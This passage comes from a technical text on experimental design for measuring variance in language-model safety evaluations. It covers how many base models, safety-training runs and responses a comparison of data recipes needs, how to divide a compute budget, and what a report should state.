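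| Each base model has its own teacher | Base-model component too high |
| Researchers select models by hand | Too high or too low, depending on the selection |
| Neighbouring checkpoints are correlated | Checkpoint component too low, run component too high |
| Rates lie close to 0 or 100 percent | Too low for tests with rates nearer the middle |

With few lineages, the estimates are still right on average if analysts keep the negative ones, but their intervals are very wide. Unequal variance across lineages also does little harm when every lineage has the same number of runs, because the average component is still correct, although the margins for individual lineages are not. More training runs will narrow a wide interval, but a biased component needs a different design, such as a second fine-tuning recipe, a record of the teachers or a random selection of models.

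## How many training runs, checkpoints and responses a comparison needs

Researchers comparing the safety of models trained on two data recipes have to decide how many base models to pretrain on each recipe, how many times to repeat the safety training, and how many responses to collect. If they have even rough estimates of the variance components from an earlier experiment, they can work out in advance how precise each plan would be.

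### The standard error of a recipe's average

Suppose each recipe has n_B base models, and each base model goes through safety training n_P times. The squared standard error of the recipe's average score is

SE² = σ²(B) / n_B + σ²(P) / (n_B × n_P)

Here σ²(B) is the variance between base models, and σ²(P) is the variance between safety-training runs, including sampling noise. Repeating the safety training shrinks only the second term, while adding base models shrinks both.

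The nested analysis of the 150 models gave estimates of 2.7 and 2.1 points for the two standard deviations. Chang and colleagues used these to calculate the standard errors for one to three base models. The last row extends the formula to twelve base models.

| Base models per recipe | 1 safety training each | 2 safety trainings each | 4 safety trainings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 points | 3.11 points | 2.93 points |
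| 2 | 2.43 points | 2.20 points | 2.07 points |
| 3 | 1.99 points | 1.79 points | 1.69 points |
| 12 | 0.99 points | 0.90 points | 0.85 points |

Two base models with one safety training run each give a more precise average than one base model with four runs. With one base model, the standard error cannot fall below 2.7 points, however often the researchers repeat the safety training. Reducing it to 1 point takes at least eight base models.

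The difference between two recipes has a standard error √2 times as large. To detect a true difference of d points 80 percent of the time, with one safety training per base model, each recipe needs

n_B = 2 × 2.8² × 3.44² / d²

The factor of 2.8 is the same as in Kaplan's minimum detectable drift.

| True difference between the recipes | Base models needed per recipe |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 |
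| 5 points | 8 |
| 4 points | 12 |
| 2 points | 47 |

If the recipes' true averages follow a normal distribution with the estimated standard deviation of 3.5 points, two randomly chosen recipes differ by about 4 points on average. A typical comparison would therefore need 12 base models per recipe, four times as many as DataDecide offers.

Researchers need even more runs if they estimate the variance from the few they have. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three seeds each and notes that an exact Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the runs, cannot give a p-value below 0.10 with so few runs. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and in two of them every run in one group beats every run in the other, so even a perfect separation gives p = 2/20. With four runs per group, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

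### How often one model per recipe gives the wrong order

Chang and colleagues also measured how often comparing one model per recipe gives the opposite order to the two recipes' six-model averages. For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, they compared every model from one recipe with every model from the other. The order was reversed in 23.4 percent of comparisons (95 percent interval 17.6 to 29.3), compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

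A comparison of one model from each recipe is more likely to reverse the order of the recipes' six-model averages when those averages are close. Comparisons reversed the order 45.0 percent of the time when the averages were less than 1 point apart, and 0.6 percent of the time when they were at least 8 points apart. For all pairs of recipes at least 2 points apart, the rate was 14.8 percent. These rates may be slightly too low, because each average includes one of the two models being compared.

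The number of base models a study needs also depends on what it measures. Base models differed more on harmless requests than on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. On harmless requests, comparisons using one model per recipe gave the opposite order 28.3 percent of the time, and reaching a standard error of 2 points would take six base models instead of three. A researcher who studies both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals should use enough base models for whichever measure varies more.

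### How many responses are enough

The standard errors above include almost no sampling noise, because the grid's test was large. With one response per prompt, sampling noise would raise the standard error for a single model from 3.4 points to about 3.9 in a test with 440 prompts, and to about 5.1 in a test with 100.

At about 1,200 responses per model, sampling adds 10 percent to the variance between single models, and so about 5 percent to the standard error. More responses than that hardly improve a comparison of recipes. Researchers should spread the responses over many prompts, unless they are studying vulnerability profiles.

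### Dividing a fixed budget

Let c_B be the cost of one pretraining run and c_P the cost of one safety training with its evaluation. The total budget is C = n_B × (c_B + n_P × c_P). Solving this for n_B and inserting the result into the formula for the standard error gives

SE² = (σ²(B) + σ²(P) / n_P) × (c_B + n_P × c_P) / C

When we multiply this out, only two terms in the numerator depend on n_P. The term σ²(B) × c_P × n_P grows with every additional safety training, and σ²(P) × c_B / n_P shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

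n_P = √( (c_B / c_P) × (σ²(P) / σ²(B)) )

The best number of safety training runs per base model therefore doesn't depend on the budget, so a larger budget should be used to add more base models.

If a pretraining run costs 100 times as much as a safety training, the best number of safety trainings per base model is √(100 × 4.41 / 7.29) = 7.8, or about eight. Eight base models with eight safety trainings each would cost as much as 864 safety trainings and reach a standard error of 1 point. Reaching about the same standard error with one safety training per base model would take twelve base models and cost as much as 1,212 safety trainings. The exact number matters little, since four or sixteen safety trainings per base model would raise the variance by only about 4 percent for the same budget.

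The ratio of pretraining compute to safety-training compute was lower for Chang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models. Pretraining each model took about 745 processor-hours, safety training took about 30, and generating and judging all its responses took about 2. With these compute requirements, it is best to run about four safety trainings per base model.

If someone else has already released the base models, c_B is close to zero, and researchers should instead use a new base model for each safety training until they run out. With six safety trainings, the standard error would be 1.4 points for six base models, 1.8 for three and 2.8 for one. Researchers who use DataDecide have only three base models per recipe. Using the released models still avoided about 56,000 processor-hours of pretraining for the 75 base models, while training and testing the models for the full grid took about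 5,000.

This allocation gives the most precise average, but separating the base-model and safety-training components still requires at least two safety-training runs on some of the base models.

Researchers who compare two safety-training methods can reduce the standard error further by applying both methods to the same base models. If the effects of base model and method are additive, differences between base models cancel. With three base models and one run of each method on each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 4.41 / 3) = 1.7 points. With three separate base models for each method, it would be 2.8 points. The reduction is smaller if the difference between the methods varies across base models.

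### The cost of repeated pretraining

Most researchers lack the computing power for the largest of these experiments. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. Each run took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds on 256 Nvidia A100 processors, or about 15,000 processor-hours, so all ten took about 150,000. Comparing two recipes with 12 such base models each would take about 370,000 processor-hours, not counting any safety training.

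Many developers of pretraining methods train each configuration only once. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for most of its models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, but notes that comparisons at this scale rarely include repeat runs with independent seeds. *SPICE* (2026) trains each configuration once and uses the computation for tuning instead of repeat runs. This can be reasonable when the expected differences between methods are much larger than the variation between seeds, but a single run can't show whether they are.

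Capability tests are a poor substitute for repeated safety tests, because a model's safety scores may vary more between seeds than its capability scores do. On Madaan and colleagues' benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.4 to 1.6 times the standard error from the choice of questions. In the 150 safety-trained models, the standard deviation between base models was about 4.5 times the standard error from the choice of prompts, if we treat the prompts as independent.

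### When only one checkpoint exists

Outside evaluators can usually access only one checkpoint of a frontier model, often through a commercial service. They can still measure how often it complies with a set of requests, compare it with another specific model, and find attacks that work much better than others. They can also check later whether the service has changed. These results are enough for a customer choosing between the two models.

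They are not enough to show that a developer's data or training method caused the result, or to predict how safe the model's successor will be. If scores varied as much here as they did in the grid, the difference between two models pretrained separately on the same recipe would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

An evaluator who still makes such a claim can at least report how much variation between runs would undermine it. If two methods have one model each and their scores differ by d points, the difference is statistically significant only if the standard deviation between models trained by the same method is below d / 2.77. That limit is 4.3 points for a 12-point difference and 1.8 points for a 5-point difference. The standard deviation in the grid was 3.4 points, so if the compared models varied as much, only the 12-point difference would be significant. Nobody has published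 the corresponding standard deviation for frontier models, so readers have to judge whether it is likely to be below the limit.

A developer can do more, and can start by repeating the safety training. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, three more safety trainings would have added about 12 percent to the cost of pretraining one model. The share may be higher for frontier models with much longer post-training. With four runs in total, the developer could estimate the average effect of its method on this base model with a standard error of about 1 point. The estimated standard deviation between runs would still be rough, with a 95 percent interval from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed value. For conclusions about the data recipe, the four runs would reduce the standard error only from 3.44 to 2.93 points.

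Neighbouring checkpoints take even less compute to obtain, since training produces them anyway. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether these checkpoints can replace repeated pretraining for estimating how much scores vary. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, 10 with different initial weights and 10 with different data orders, and evaluated the checkpoints on capability benchmarks. Benchmarks whose scores moved more between a run's final checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order).

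This result helps a developer predict which benchmarks will be noisy, but not how large the variation between runs will be. R² would be 1 even if the variation between runs were twice the variation between checkpoints on every benchmark. To estimate that size, the developer would have to measure the ratio of the two on smaller models and assume that it stays the same for larger ones. The evidence also comes from models without safety training, so a developer interested in refusals would have to give each neighbouring pretraining checkpoint its own safety training.

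Seeds can also change a conclusion that looks stable across checkpoints. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated one comparison of 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds. Its method improved the average benchmark score by 1.7 to 1.9 points each time, and this 0.2-point spread was well below the standard deviation of 0.5 points between checkpoints. But on the grammar test BLiMP, the estimated effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. More checkpoints from one run do not solve this problem. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of that run and groups its errors by run.

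A third option is to repeat only the end of pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports results for three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model that shared the first 90 percent of training and finished on different data. Their average scores on ten tasks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 percent. Two additional endings take only a fifth of the compute of a full run, but runs can diverge long before the last 10 percent of training. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, the weights of the two runs became 86 percent as far apart as those of runs with different seeds within the first 4 percent of training. A difference in weights is not the same as a difference in behaviour, but repeating only the end probably misses much of the variation between full runs.

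None of these options measures how much safety would change if the developer repeated pretraining. Chang and colleagues tried to use measurements of the base model, taken before safety training, to predict the part of a vulnerability profile that is specific to one pretraining run, but their predictions did not meet the thresholds they had set in advance. Developers could repeat pretraining on the same data with much smaller models, but they would have to assume that safety varies similarly between runs at full size.

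### What a report should state

Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare repeating a training run to measuring one object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length. Even authors who can't afford to repeat a run can report enough detail for others to combine their results with those of other studies:

- **The claim:** whether it concerns one model, a fine-tuning method applied to one base model, or a whole training procedure.
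- **The lineage:** the exact weights or service version, the date of the test, the base model and its data recipe, and any teacher or merged models.
- **The repetitions:** the number of pretraining runs, fine-tuning runs and checkpoints, which runs share a base model, what each seed controls, and whether the hardware changed between runs.
- **Every run's score:** separate results instead of only an average, including failed runs, and how the authors chose the checkpoint.
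- **The test:** the prompts and how they are grouped, the number of responses to each, the temperature, and the judge with its instructions.
- **The labels:** results for each prompt and response, so that others can estimate the sampling noise and compare vulnerability profiles.
- **The error bars:** whether they show a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and which sources of variation they include.
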